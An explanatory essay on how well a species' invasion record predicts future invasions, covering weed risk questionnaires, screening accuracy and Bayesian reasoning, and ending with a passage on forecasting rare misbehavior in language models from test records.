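A completed assessment shows how many points come from a species' invasion record. The University of Florida agricultural institute's *Australia/New Zealand Weed Risk Assessment adapted for Florida* scores elephant grass (*Pennisetum purpureum*), a tall African fodder grass that people have proposed growing in Florida for biofuel. The grass scored 18, far above the cut-off for rejection.

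| Part of the questionnaire | Answers that changed the score | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own record | Established abroad (+2), farm weed (+4), environmental weed (+4) | 10 |
| Its relatives' record | Weeds in the same genus | 2 |
| Climate | Grows in a broad range of climates (+1) and with rainfall like Florida's (+1) | 2 |
| Undesirable traits | Grows on infertile soil (+1), forms dense thickets (+1), palatable to livestock (−1) | 1 |
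| Plant type | Grass | 1 |
| Reproduction | Viable seed (+1), spreads from fragments or shoots (+1) | 2 |
| Dispersal | Spread by people (+1) and wind (+1), unlikely to contaminate produce (−1) | 1 |
| Persistence | Tolerates cutting or cultivation (+1), few seeds (−1), herbicides control it (−1) | −1 |
| **Total** | | **18** |

Without the points for its own record of past invasions, elephant grass would score 8 and still be rejected. If the points for its weedy relatives were also removed, it would score 6 and go to further evaluation. The institute's answers to 26 questions about the plant's biology added only four points in total, because the reassuring answers offset many of the worrying ones.

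One of those four points is itself based on a record, that of the plant's relatives. FAO justifies the extra point for grasses on the grounds that a large proportion of the grass family are weeds in some setting. It justifies the question about nitrogen-fixing woody plants in the same way, because many of their relatives are weeds too.

Elephant grass would score lower with a record of failed introductions than with the answers about its record left blank. If people had introduced it repeatedly and it had never established, the Hawaiian deduction would lower its score from 8 to 6, even with the points for its relatives.

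Buffelgrass's score depends less on its record. Chimera gave it 19 points in Hawaii, eight of them for its own record and its relatives'. The other 11 would still have put it in the high-risk group, because it forms dense mats, carries fire, produces seed within a year and travels by wind, water and animals. A plant that has never invaded anywhere can therefore score high enough to be rejected, but only if it has enough of the listed traits.

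### Accuracy in six regions

The main evidence that the WRA works outside Australia is *Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008), which compared tests from New Zealand, Hawaii alone, Hawaii together with other Pacific islands, the Czech Republic, Japan's Bonin Islands and Florida. On average, the system correctly identified 90 percent of major invaders and 70 percent of harmless plants.

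The system often left plants undecided, so four of the six tests added a short second screen for those plants. In *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment for the United States*, a conference talk by Gordon (2008), the second screen reduced the undecided share from 27 percent of plants to 10 percent.

The harmless plants that the system failed to clear include those it rejected and those on which it reached no decision. If a country refuses all rejected and undecided plants, and about 4 percent of introduced plants become invasive, only about one in nine of the refused plants would be an invader.

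Gordon and colleagues also estimated that the system would make the right decision for more than 80 percent of plants of unknown status, if minor invaders count as invasive. That estimate depends on the mix of plants. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system* found that the regional tests differed in their share of invaders and in how much evidence assessors needed before answering a question, but that such differences had relatively little effect on overall accuracy. Overall accuracy doesn't show how the errors divide between missed invaders and refused harmless plants, which matters more to a border service.

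### Shorter questionnaires

If a few questions carry most of the information, assessors could skip the rest. In *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*, Weber, Panetta and colleagues (2009) fitted a decision tree to the WRA's decisions on plants that were proposed for import or already held in Australian seed and plant collections. Grasses were among the plants most likely to be rejected, and palms were among the most likely to be accepted.

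The tree used only five of 35 variables: whether people spread the plant by accident, whether it has weedy relatives, whether it is a weed elsewhere, whether it tolerates cutting, cultivation or fire, and whether it can reproduce without seed. The tree gave the same outcome as the full questionnaire for 71 percent of species.

The team then removed the variables that depend on people. The new tree used climate breadth, reproduction within a year, self-fertilization and tolerance of disturbance. It agreed with the full questionnaire for 65 percent of species, even without a question about weediness elsewhere. That question did not come first in the larger tree, which Weber and colleagues took as a sign that the WRA can catch plants with no history of being weeds. The buffelgrass score supports this conclusion, at least for plants with many weedy traits.

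Both percentages measure agreement with the questionnaire, not how often the tree was right about the plants. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and the full questionnaire is right about 80 of 100 plants. A tree that agrees with it on 71 could be right about as few as 51, if the tree is wrong in every disagreement, or as many as 91, if the disagreements include all 20 of the questionnaire's errors. Reichard and Hamilton's tree for woody plants, by contrast, was scored on whether it correctly predicted which plants had established.

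Agreement of 71 percent is also hard to judge without knowing how common each outcome was. If the questionnaire had rejected 60 percent of the plants, a rule that rejected every plant would agree with it 60 percent of the time.

Conser, DiTomaso and colleagues (2014) compared a shorter questionnaire with known outcomes in *A plant risk evaluation tool for assessing the invasive potential of ornamental plants*. Their Plant Risk Evaluation tool, meant for nurseries, has 29 questions drawn from other assessments. Three evaluators applied it and the Australian Weed Risk Assessment (WRA) to between 127 and 177 ornamental plants already known to be invasive or harmless.

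Both systems flagged 95 to 100 percent of the invasive plants. The new tool cleared 98 percent of the harmless ones, while the WRA cleared only 39 percent, below its average of 70 percent in the six regions. If those rates held for new ornamentals, and 4 percent of them were invasive, about two-thirds of the plants flagged by the new tool would be invasive, compared with 6 percent of those flagged by the WRA. The new tool's form was shorter but took just as long to complete, so the improvement came from better questions or scoring.

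The US Department of Agriculture has a statistical version of the WRA. It compares a plant's risk score with the scores of the 204 species that the department used to develop and test the model, and it reports how uncertain the result is (USDA, *Completed WRAs Summary*). The department may start an assessment when someone asks to import a plant, when a new weed turns up in the country, or when someone petitions to have a plant listed (USDA APHIS, *Noxious Weeds Program Risk Assessments*).

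### The Fish and Wildlife Service's screen

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service can ban imports of animals it lists as "injurious", but people import thousands of species, so it needs a quick way to decide which ones to examine. It based its screen on Hayes and Barry's finding that climate match, invasion history and the number of individuals introduced help predict whether many kinds of organisms will become established.

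The assessor puts the species in one of four categories of invasion history and then checks whether its climate match reaches 0.002, the level that raises concern that the species could become established.

| Invasion history | What the assessor has found | Risk if the climate match is 0.002 or more | Risk if it is lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The species has established outside its native range, and reliable sources document harm there | High | Uncertain |
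| Low | It has established abroad, and reliable sources document no significant harm, or people have traded it heavily for at least ten years with little or no sign of establishment | Uncertain | Low |
| Data Deficient | It has established abroad, but the evidence about harm is missing or weak | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| No Known Nonnative Population | Nobody has moved it, or it has not established and there is no evidence of heavy trade for ten years, or its native range is unclear | Uncertain | Uncertain |

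A high history rating requires harm that has been documented, not just predicted, so a species that has spread widely is rated only Data Deficient if no one has studied its effects. Assessors also describe the species' biology, including its diseases and any danger to people, but these features change the risk category only if they have caused documented harm in an invaded area.

The Service considers the number of individuals introduced only when deciding whether to give a species a low history rating. It counts trade in the millions of organisms as heavy, though this is not a precise threshold. A fish that millions of hobbyists have kept for decades has presumably had many chances to escape, so its failure to establish is much stronger evidence of low risk than the same failure by a fish sold in small numbers. Even ten years of heavy trade may be too short to reveal the risk from a species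 that spreads only after a long delay.

The Service always rates a species without a record as Uncertain. *Ludwigia ovalis*, an East Asian pond plant sold for aquariums, has a climate match high enough to raise concern. But the Service found no documented introductions into the wild outside its native range and little information about how much it is traded, so it could not rate the plant as high or low risk.

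The Australian questionnaire instead gives no points to a plant with an unknown record, which moves the plant toward acceptance unless its traits count against it.

Few species are likely to be rated low risk, because that requires both a low history rating and a climate match below 0.002. A fish that people have traded by the million for decades without any escape would still be rated Uncertain if the climate suited it in an area the size of Connecticut. Low history ratings are also much less common than either Data Deficient or No Known Nonnative Population, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, and both of those always lead to Uncertain. The screen can identify species already known to cause harm, but other methods are needed to recognize most harmless ones.

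When the result for a freshwater fish is uncertain, the Service can follow up with a Bayesian network, which combines probabilities for the species' known and projected characteristics. The Service has no standard follow-up for other groups and refers assessors to outside tools, including the WRA. It therefore considers a species' record and climate first, and turns to traits when the result is still uncertain.

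### Do more questions make a better screen?

In *Weed risk assessment*, Hulme reviewed statistical models, scored questionnaires and expert judgment, and found problems common to all of them. Assessors lack an objective measure of the harm weeds do, invasions are complex and nonlinear, and experts have cognitive biases. He recommended consistent definitions of harm, realistic base rates, better treatment of uncertainty and training for assessors. But he warned that even an improved assessment might predict no better than a plant's invasion history and climate match alone.

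Hulme presented this as a possibility, and the evidence is mixed. Most of elephant grass's points came from its record and its relatives, and a simple rule based on record and climate would also have rejected it. By contrast, Reichard and Hamilton's full model caught many established plants that had no record elsewhere, though it also raised false alarms. Traits may therefore add little to predictions about well-known weeds but a lot to predictions about plants with no record. To settle this, researchers would have to test both methods on the same plants and compare the results separately for plants with and without records.

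Hulme suggested scenario planning as an alternative, in which managers prepare for several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. He thought it suited weeds because people can survey them quickly, and because many are established long before they spread, which leaves time to find them. Scenario planning would also cover "sleeper weeds" that are already in the country, which no import screen can stop.

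*Predicting biofuel invasiveness*, by Larissa Smith, Daniel Tekiela and Jacob Barney, makes a more specific criticism. Many biofuel crops are tall, fast-growing perennial grasses, and the qualities that make them productive could also make them invasive. The researchers used the Australian and US systems to score 16 candidate biofuel crops, 14 ordinary farm crops and 10 invasive species that people had originally grown on farms. If the systems worked, the farm crops should have scored well below the invaders.

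GBIF's *Assessing weed risk assessments* reports that two screening systems used by governments rated barley, rice, canola and alfalfa as high risk, and that one scored cereal rye higher than kudzu, a vine that has overrun parts of the southeastern United States. Barney said in *Risk assessment models prove unreliable at predicting which biofuel crops are likely* (2015) that most of the species had high scores, including crops the team had expected to score low. The researchers recommended field tests to see whether the plants escape.

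The result is partly due to relying on a species' record. Farmers have planted barley and rice in so many countries that the crops have had many chances to sprout in the wrong field and be listed as weeds. The questionnaire adds points for the listing but cannot adjust for how often the crops were planted, and the deduction for domestication can offset only some of those points.

Smith, Tekiela and Barney also argued that the systems could not deal accurately with broad variation within a species. Elephant grass offers some support for this. If a breeder produced a completely sterile variety, changing the answer about viable seed would lower its score on the Hawaiian scale from 18 to 16. If the assessor also decided that wind no longer spread the plant, the score would fall to 14. The system would still reject the sterile variety, largely because of fertile elephant grass's record elsewhere.

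Doria Gordon and 25 other researchers rejected the study's conclusion in *Weed Risk Assessments Are an Effective Component of Invasion Risk Management* (Gordon, Flory and colleagues, 2016). They questioned both the comparison and its outcome, and said the study misrepresented how useful the tools are.

The Australian system's purpose gives their side some support. *The Australian Weed Risk Assessment System* (2008), from the European plant protection organization EPPO, describes it as a method for plants that are not yet in a country or have only a limited distribution there. Nobody needs a border screen to decide whether to admit barley, so a false alarm about it does no harm. But a new biofuel grass is the kind of plant the system should be able to assess, and its failure to separate familiar crops from invaders is a reason to doubt its rejections of such grasses.

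Hulme was one of the 26 signatories of the reply, which defended screening as one part of managing invasions. Signing it was less of a reversal than it seems, because someone can think a questionnaire predicts poorly by itself and still want a border service to use it alongside surveys and early control.

### Testing on plants with known outcomes

Tests of these systems use plants already known to have become invasive or not, and the assessor may know which did. That knowledge can affect the answers, since many of the questions require judgment. An assessor who knows that a vine has overrun a forest may be quicker to decide that it "smothers" other plants.

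The two grass assessments show how much room assessors have for judgment. Chimera found reports of buffelgrass as a crop weed in its native range, but left the farm-weed question blank because nobody had measured the damage. UF/IFAS answered yes for elephant grass, citing a list of major Pacific weeds and an atlas that named the grass as a principal weed in four countries, including two in its native range, Ghana and Mozambique. Both decisions are defensible, but a yes to that question can add four points, enough to move a plant from further evaluation to rejection.

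The outcomes a system is supposed to predict can also be used directly as evidence for its answers. The elephant grass assessment was part of a test of the system in Florida, and one source used to show that the grass is an environmental weed lists it as one in the southeastern United States. The answer would have been yes anyway, because the institute also cited southern Africa and the Galápagos. For a plant with a shorter record, such a source could decide the result.

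To test the system against expert opinion in Hawaii, assessors used it to score 200 plants, and 25 professionals rated the same plants as major pests, minor pests or not pests. The Big Island Invasive Species Committee reports that the system correctly identified 95 percent of the major pests and 85 percent of the non-pests. Without the second screen, it correctly identified 66 percent of the non-pests.

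Local experts know a lot about which plants cause trouble, so their ratings are reasonable evidence. But they also read about weeds in other countries. If a botanist rates a plant as a pest in Hawaii partly because of its reputation in Australia, the answer to a question about whether it is a weed elsewhere will predict the botanist's rating better than it predicts the plant's behavior.

The choice of plants creates a separate problem. According to EPPO, the developers calibrated the Australian system on introduced plants that had been in Australia for long enough. This was sensible, because a recent arrival might not have had time to spread. But plants that reached Australia long ago have often reached many other countries too, so they have had more time to build up a record than a plant that has just entered trade. As in Reichard and Hamilton's study, some of that record may date from after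 the plant's arrival.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a screen catches every invader that has a record of invading elsewhere and half of those that don't. It will catch 90 percent of the invaders in a test where 80 percent have records, but only 60 percent of future invaders if 20 percent of them have records when they reach the border. A test on plants that have already been introduced to many places will therefore exaggerate the accuracy of any screen that depends on their history in those places.

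Lonsdale thinks the plants without a record matter most to a weed assessment. People usually ask to import a plant because they want to grow it, and the assessor has to decide whether a species unknown as a weed elsewhere could become one. To do that properly, the assessor would need to know what triggers an invasion, which Lonsdale says ecologists still don't understand.

A stricter test would hide each plant's name and outcome from the assessor and allow only evidence published before the plant arrived. Researchers could also count how many of the plants that Australia has assessed and accepted since 1997 later became weeds. The rejected plants were kept out, so to estimate how many would have been harmless, researchers would need to look at countries with similar climates that let them in.

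## Why would a record predict better than knowledge of the organism, and when does it fail?

A past invasion tests the whole organism in a real community, so its outcome reflects traits and interactions that nobody has measured. A shrub that has spread across part of New Zealand has germinated in foreign soil, set seed with or without the local pollinators, and survived the local insects and diseases. An assessor can use that result without knowing which of the shrub's traits made it possible. An assessor forecasting the same result from traits would have to know which ones matter, find measurements of them and combine them correctly. Leaving one out can spoil the forecast, as happened with the silver carp's leaping.

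The National Academies committee gave a biological reason for the same difficulty. Traits rarely work in isolation, and they evolve together as integrated sets. A table of seed masses and growth rates lists each trait separately, usually as measured in one place, but whether a species invades depends on how its traits work together.

Success in one place helps predict success in another only if the same species tend to do well in both.

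### How far should a record move the estimate?

Suppose introduced species have, on average, a 10 percent chance of invading any one place (an invented figure). An assessor learns that one species has invaded three of the four places where people introduced it. How much the assessor should raise the estimate for that species depends on how much species differ in their chance of invading.

Statisticians often describe such differences with a *beta distribution*, a curve over all the possible chances from 0 to 1. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set its shape, and its average is *a* / (*a* + *b*). Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the rule for updating it: after *r* successes in *n* trials, *a* becomes *a* + *r*, and *b* becomes *b* + *n* − *r*. The new estimate is therefore

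(*a* + *r*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

In effect, the assessor starts out as if *a* successes and *b* failures had already happened, then adds the real ones.

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 1.8, the average chance of invading a given place is 10 percent, but nearly half the species have less than a 1 percent chance, and about one in twenty has a better than even chance. A species that has invaded three of four places is probably in the second group, and its estimate rises to 3.2 / 6, or 53 percent. For a species that has invaded none of the four, the estimate falls to 0.2 / 6, or 3 percent.

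Now let *a* be 10 and *b* be 90. The average is still 10 percent, but nearly all the species have a chance between about 5 and 17 percent. The same record as before is now almost worthless for prediction. Three invasions in four places look mostly like luck and raise the estimate only to 13 / 104, or 12.5 percent. With no invasions in four places, it falls to 10 / 104, or 9.6 percent.

Differences between species account for 1 / (*a* + *b* + 1) of the variation in outcomes. The table adds a case between the two extremes.

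| *a* and *b* | Variation due to species | Estimate after three invasions in four places | Estimate after none in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 1.8 | 33% | 53% | 3% |
| 0.9 and 8.1 | 10% | 30% | 7% |
| 10 and 90 | 1% | 12.5% | 9.6% |

A record can be useful even when the species is not the main cause of the outcome. In the middle row, nine-tenths of the variation comes from the place, the size of the release and luck, but a record of three invasions in four places still triples the estimate.

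If species hardly differ in their average chance of invading, measuring their traits can't separate good invaders from bad ones either, unless the assessor also considers the place. So a record should predict better than traits when species differ a lot in that chance and the measured traits explain little of the difference.

### Does the outcome depend on the species or the place?

Redding and colleagues (2019), in *Location-level processes drive the establishment of alien bird populations worldwide*, found that local conditions at the release site had the most influence on whether introduced birds established populations.

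Among mammals, too, success depends partly on the species. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* (Capellini, Baker and colleagues, 2015) cites smaller-scale studies in which a species' success in one location strongly predicted its success in others. When a generally successful species failed somewhere, it was usually because the habitat was unsuitable or too few animals were introduced.

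These findings are compatible, as the middle row of the table illustrates. They also suggest that a success should usually count for more than a failure. A mammal that has established somewhere can evidently live and breed outside its native range, while a failure may have been due to the species, the habitat or the release of only three animals. The beta calculation gives every trial the same weight, so it is too simple when some trials had no chance of success.

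Haubrock and colleagues challenge the use of species-level records, arguing that invasiveness is a property of populations rather than of species. They compared populations of six introduced invertebrates in European rivers, including the zebra mussel, the killer shrimp and the New Zealand mud snail. The mud snail's numbers rose in France, Hungary and Luxembourg but fell in Denmark.

Spread also varied between countries. The team fitted a curve to the speed of each species' spread in each country, with an exponent that sets how quickly the spread slows. For the bladder snail, the exponent was 0.26 in the United Kingdom and 4.40 in Greece. In the long run, each doubling of the time since the first record would therefore cut the speed by about 16 percent in the United Kingdom and 95 percent in Greece.

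The team then compared the population trends with a 55-question screening kit that scores a whole species for a given country. The kit rated the species as high risk in 19 of 20 assessments, all but the gravel snail in Hungary. But the species' numbers were rising in only five of the 20 cases and falling in three, with no clear trend in the other 12.

This is good evidence that one label for a species can hide a lot of local variation. It is weaker evidence against using records to predict establishment. Haubrock and colleagues chose the six species because they were the most common introduced invertebrates in the data. All six have established in several countries, and the variation is in what happened afterward. A flat trend doesn't make a high rating wrong, since the mud snail has been in Britain since 1852 and its populations may have stopped growing in many places. Of the 228 trends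 the team tested, 208 were not statistically significant, so some of the differences between populations may be noise. The team also accepts that some species have traits that make them more likely to invade.

Knowledge of the organism can be a better predictor than its record when the outcome depends mainly on how well the species suits the place. A palm might have invaded all four tropical islands where it was introduced, but anyone who knows that frost kills it can predict that it will fail in Norway. The Australian weed questionnaire allows for this by giving a plant's record less weight when the climates differ. A record is most useful when the new place resembles the old ones in the ways that matter to the species, and judging that takes some knowledge of its biology.

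### Popular species collect more records

A rival explanation for why records predict invasions has little to do with the organism. People move some species much more than others. A species they move often has more chances to build up a record, and it is also likely to arrive at the next place in larger numbers.

If two garden plants each have a 10 percent chance of establishing every time someone introduces them, they are equally good invaders, but their records can still differ. Suppose gardeners have introduced the first plant once in each of 30 countries and the second once in each of two. The first has a 96 percent chance of having established in at least one country, compared with 19 percent for the second. Someone who screens plants by asking only whether they have invaded before will probably flag the first and clear the second.

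Now suppose that both plants reach a new country, the popular one in ten separate shipments and the obscure one in one. The popular plant has a 65 percent chance of establishing, and the obscure plant 10 percent. The record would have predicted this difference correctly, but only because both the record and the outcome depended on how often each plant was shipped.

Introducing more individuals makes a species more likely to establish. *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) combined 56 studies and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44. In 11 experiments that supplied raw data, releasing ten times as many individuals multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. If ten individuals had a 20 percent chance, a hundred would have a chance of about 74 percent. Most of the change came between 10 and 100 individuals,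 so a failed release of five is very weak evidence that a species can't establish.

Historical data on this effect are open to dispute. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* argues that researchers who compile old release numbers assume people released birds mainly to establish them and stopped once they succeeded. If people instead kept releasing a bird after it was established, its success would have caused the high total rather than resulted from it. This is a reasonable objection to the historical bird studies, but it doesn't apply to the experiments, where the researchers chose the numbers in advance.

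Cassey and colleagues also found that the number of individuals had a smaller effect in analyses that included other variables. One possible reason is that this number partly reflects characteristics of the species, such as how many young it produces each year. The two are hard to separate because people don't choose species at random.

### Who gets introduced

Capellini and colleagues compared 172 mammal species that people had introduced somewhere with 346 that they had not. The introduced species had larger litters, bred more often and had longer reproductive lives. Larger litters were also associated with establishment among introduced species and with spread among established ones. People had therefore tended to introduce mammals that were better equipped to invade, probably because they preferred game animals and species that were easy to find, transport and breed.

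This selection may make traits look less useful than they are. If importers mostly choose prolific mammals, the introduced species will be more alike in litter size than mammals in general, so litter size will be less helpful for telling successes from failures. This affects a record less, because a record can reflect differences the importers didn't select for.

Capellini and colleagues found that mammals introduced to more places were more likely to establish and spread, but part of that result follows from their definitions. They measured introduction effort by the number of places, and counted a species as successful if it succeeded in at least one. If a species has a 10 percent chance in each place, its chance of succeeding somewhere is 34 percent with four places and 65 percent with ten. The correlation would appear even if the number of animals released at each place made no difference.

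In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2006) tried to separate traffic from people's other relationships with animals. They tested 20 factors on all 2,362 freshwater fishes, mammals and birds native to either continent. The two strongest predictors at every step were propagule pressure and *human affiliation*, meaning that the species is domesticated, is kept as a pet or lives alongside people, as house mice do. Affiliation still predicted success after they controlled for propagule pressure.

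That result counts against the idea that traffic explains everything. An animal that thrives in barns and cities will find them on the next continent too, so affiliation with people may be a real advantage that a record would correctly reflect. But records of escaped pets are incomplete, and if a study's measure of propagule pressure misses some of the traffic, the study may attribute the effect of that traffic to affiliation.

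People's preferences don't always favor good invaders. In the same data, people were much more likely to introduce game species than species that nobody hunts, but the game species tended to do worse at establishing and spreading. Being a game species, like fast growth in the Great Lakes fishes, helped at one stage and hurt at a later one.

### Separating the organism from the traffic

To tell the two explanations apart, a study has to compare species that have had similar opportunities, so it needs the number of attempts as well as the number of successes. A list of invaded countries would show three invasions both for a species introduced to four places and for one introduced to thirty. If species vary as widely as in the first example, the estimated chance of invading a new place is 53 percent for the species with four introductions and 10 percent for the one with thirty.

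The study also has to control for how many individuals of each species arrived in the test region, in how many releases, and how long ago. It should account for how people use the species and how well the climate suits it, and should count only earlier invasions, from before the species arrived there. If species with higher success rates elsewhere still do better with these controls, the record must reflect something about the organism.

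Few studies can meet these requirements. Bomford's team partly met them for reptiles and amphibians by using each species' success rate in other introductions instead of a simple yes or no. But a success rate is accurate only if the failures are counted, and many failures were never recorded.

The evidence on mammals and human affiliation suggests that both explanations are partly right. How much the difference matters depends on the decision. A port inspector who wants to know which species will establish next year can use the record whatever the reason it works, as long as trade stays much as it is now. An agency considering a new import also has to consider why a plant's record is clean. It may be clean because few people have ever grown the plant, which will change if a chain of nurseries starts selling it.

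### What a clean record is worth

If a species has a probability *p* of invading in each of *n* independent and comparable trials, the probability that it never invades is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how high *p* could plausibly be after *n* failures, set this equal to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true chance were higher than 3/*n*, a run of *n* failures would happen less than 5 percent of the time.

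This is the *rule of three*, which doctors use for complications they have not yet seen. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths. They gave it for series of more than 30 patients; the exact figure is better for shorter ones.

The table shows the upper bound for different numbers of failed introductions, along with the estimates from the two extreme beta distributions.

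| Introductions, none of which led to invasion | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three | Estimate if species differ greatly | Estimate if species are nearly alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 53% | 75% | 3.3% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 1.7% | 9.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 0.6% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.07% | 2.5% |

Four failed introductions alone can't rule out that a species invades half the places it reaches. It takes about 300 failures to bring the upper bound on its invasion rate down to 1 percent, and very few species can have had that many documented introductions without a success.

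But the bound can be far higher than the best estimate. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent, which radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent. The old agent, however, had caused such reactions in only 0.15 percent of patients. Winkler and colleagues started from that rate, allowed for the chance that the new agent was several times worse, and estimated the risk at 0.022 percent.

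They also warn that using the upper bound to be cautious can backfire. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false positive rate understated her chance of having the disorder, putting it below 2 percent, when a realistic estimate of that rate put it at 5.3 percent.

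For species, the natural starting point is the base rate and some idea of how much species differ. If the average risk is 10 percent, then after 30 failures to invade, the estimate falls to 0.6 percent if species differ greatly, but only to 7.7 percent if they are nearly alike. We rarely know which is true, so we should be wary of any precise risk figure for a species with no recorded invasions.

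The trials also have to be comparable. Thirty releases of two or three individuals may be little evidence, because establishment depends so much on how many are released. Ten failures in cold countries are weak evidence about a warm one, and if the same cold winter killed the species each time, they aren't ten independent trials. A trial may also not be over yet, as the Nile perch's long delay in Lake Victoria showed.

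### Species with no record

A species that nobody has ever moved has no record of invasions or failures, so its estimate stays at the average of 10 percent, as the table's top row shows. An assessor who enters "no known invasions" for both this species and one that has failed 30 times is treating the untested species as if it had been shown to be low-risk. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service avoids this mistake in its screen by rating species without a record as Uncertain, but someone must still decide what to do about them.

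Species with no record of past invasions are common among new arrivals. *Global rise in emerging alien species results from increased accessibility of new source pools* (Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues, 2018) uses 45,984 first records. Each gives the year when someone first detected an introduced species in a country or island where it later established. Between 2000 and 2005, a quarter of the first records were of species that had never before been recorded outside their native range.

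The share was about half for mollusks, a third for crustaceans and vascular plants, and a quarter for fishes, mammals and insects. For birds it was only one in 16, partly because people keep trading the same species and releasing them, including in religious ceremonies in Asia.

By these figures, a screen that flagged every species with a record elsewhere, and no others, could have caught at most three-quarters of the new establishments in those years, and at most half of those by mollusks. The European Union's list of the most aggressive introduced species has the same limit because it covers species already known as invaders, according to Senckenberg's *Up to 16 % of Animal and Plant Species are Potential Emigrants* (2018), a press release about the study.

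The quarter may be somewhat too high, since the database will have missed some earlier introductions. But an assessor can't use an introduction that nobody recorded, so the figure is probably about right for screening. More importantly, Seebens and colleagues counted established species, many of which will never spread far or do harm, so we can't tell from their figures what share of the damaging invaders had no record.

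For 150 years, first-time invaders have made up about the same share of new records of vascular plants, mammals and fishes. Seebens and colleagues think the supply of potential invaders has not run down because trade keeps reaching new regions and bringing in species that previously had no way to travel. They estimate that only about a quarter of the insects with the potential to establish abroad have done so, compared with 65 percent of the birds. These model estimates are rough, but they suggest that invasion records will remain much more complete for birds than for insects.

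Even when a species has a record, the record is often short. In the database, 58 percent of species had established in only one country or island outside their native range, while the domestic pigeon had done so in 197. An assessor will therefore often have to judge a species from one success and an unknown number of attempts, because the database doesn't count failed introductions. Without those failures, the 58 percent can't show that a single establishment is a poor predictor of another, especially since it includes recent arrivals and species that people have introduced only once.

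For a species with no record, the assessor must rely on its traits, its relatives and the climate of its native range. Relatives are a reasonable guide, at least for mammals. Capellini and colleagues measured how closely success followed the family tree, on a scale from 0 (no resemblance between relatives) to 1, and found intermediate values for introduction, establishment and spread. If a species' close relatives have invaded 30 percent of the places they reached, an assessor could sensibly start above the general average of 10 percent, though not necessarily as high as 30. The relatives' record has the same weakness as the species' own, because popular genera have had more chances to invade.

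Trait models have a different problem with newcomers. Researchers build them from species that people moved in the past, but people now move a different mix of species. Until the early twentieth century, introduced birds came mostly from Europe and its colonies, while recent ones come largely through the pet trade, from areas near its main hubs. A model built on birds that colonists chose to release may therefore be a poor guide to escaped pet birds.

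## How well does an AI model's past behavior predict its future behavior?

AI developers can now forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary conversations, usually to within a factor of two to five. They can't yet do this for very rare failures, and their forecasts assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one.

This section is about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer trains the model on huge amounts of text, and it then generates a reply to whatever a user enters (the *prompt*). The same prompt can produce different replies because the model generates words partly at random, so one harmless reply is weak evidence that the next will be harmless.

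### What the record consists of

A model's *behavioral record* is what people have observed it doing in tests and in use. Before releasing a model, developers often test it on prompts they expect to cause trouble. These tests can show what the model can do wrong, but not how often it will do it. If a model fails on 10 of 100 prompts that its predecessor failed on, we still don't know its failure rate on ordinary prompts.

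A developer can measure that rate directly from logs of real use, but a model has no such logs until it is released. Before then, the developer can look at how its earlier models behaved, as an assessor looks at the relatives of an unknown plant.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A test of a thousand prompts can easily miss a failure that will occur many times once millions of people are using the model. To get more information out of a small test, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply to it will show the unwanted behavior, instead of recording only whether the prompt produced a bad reply. A prompt that gets a bad reply once in 10,000 tries has an elicitation probability of 0.01 percent, but a tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a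 pass.

Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. The team used extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood. It led them to expect that, for large *n*,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are positive constants. Taking logarithms of both sides turns this into a straight line. The team fitted the line to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

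If *C* is 32 and *k* is 0.301 (both invented values) and logarithms are base 10, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves −log *Q*.

| Number of prompts | −log *Q* | Elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts can measure the values in the first two rows and calculate those in the other two. The test would probably produce no bad replies, but the developer could still forecast that the riskiest of 100,000 prompts will produce one about one time in ten.

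Jones and colleagues tried the method on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than that. But nearly all of these probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was less than two percentage points.

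A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the tested prompts, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give the developer false confidence.

The extreme-value method had a much larger advantage at forecasting the share of prompts that would routinely bring out the behavior, when such prompts were too rare to expect even one in the test. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average, while the simpler method's were off by a factor of thousands.

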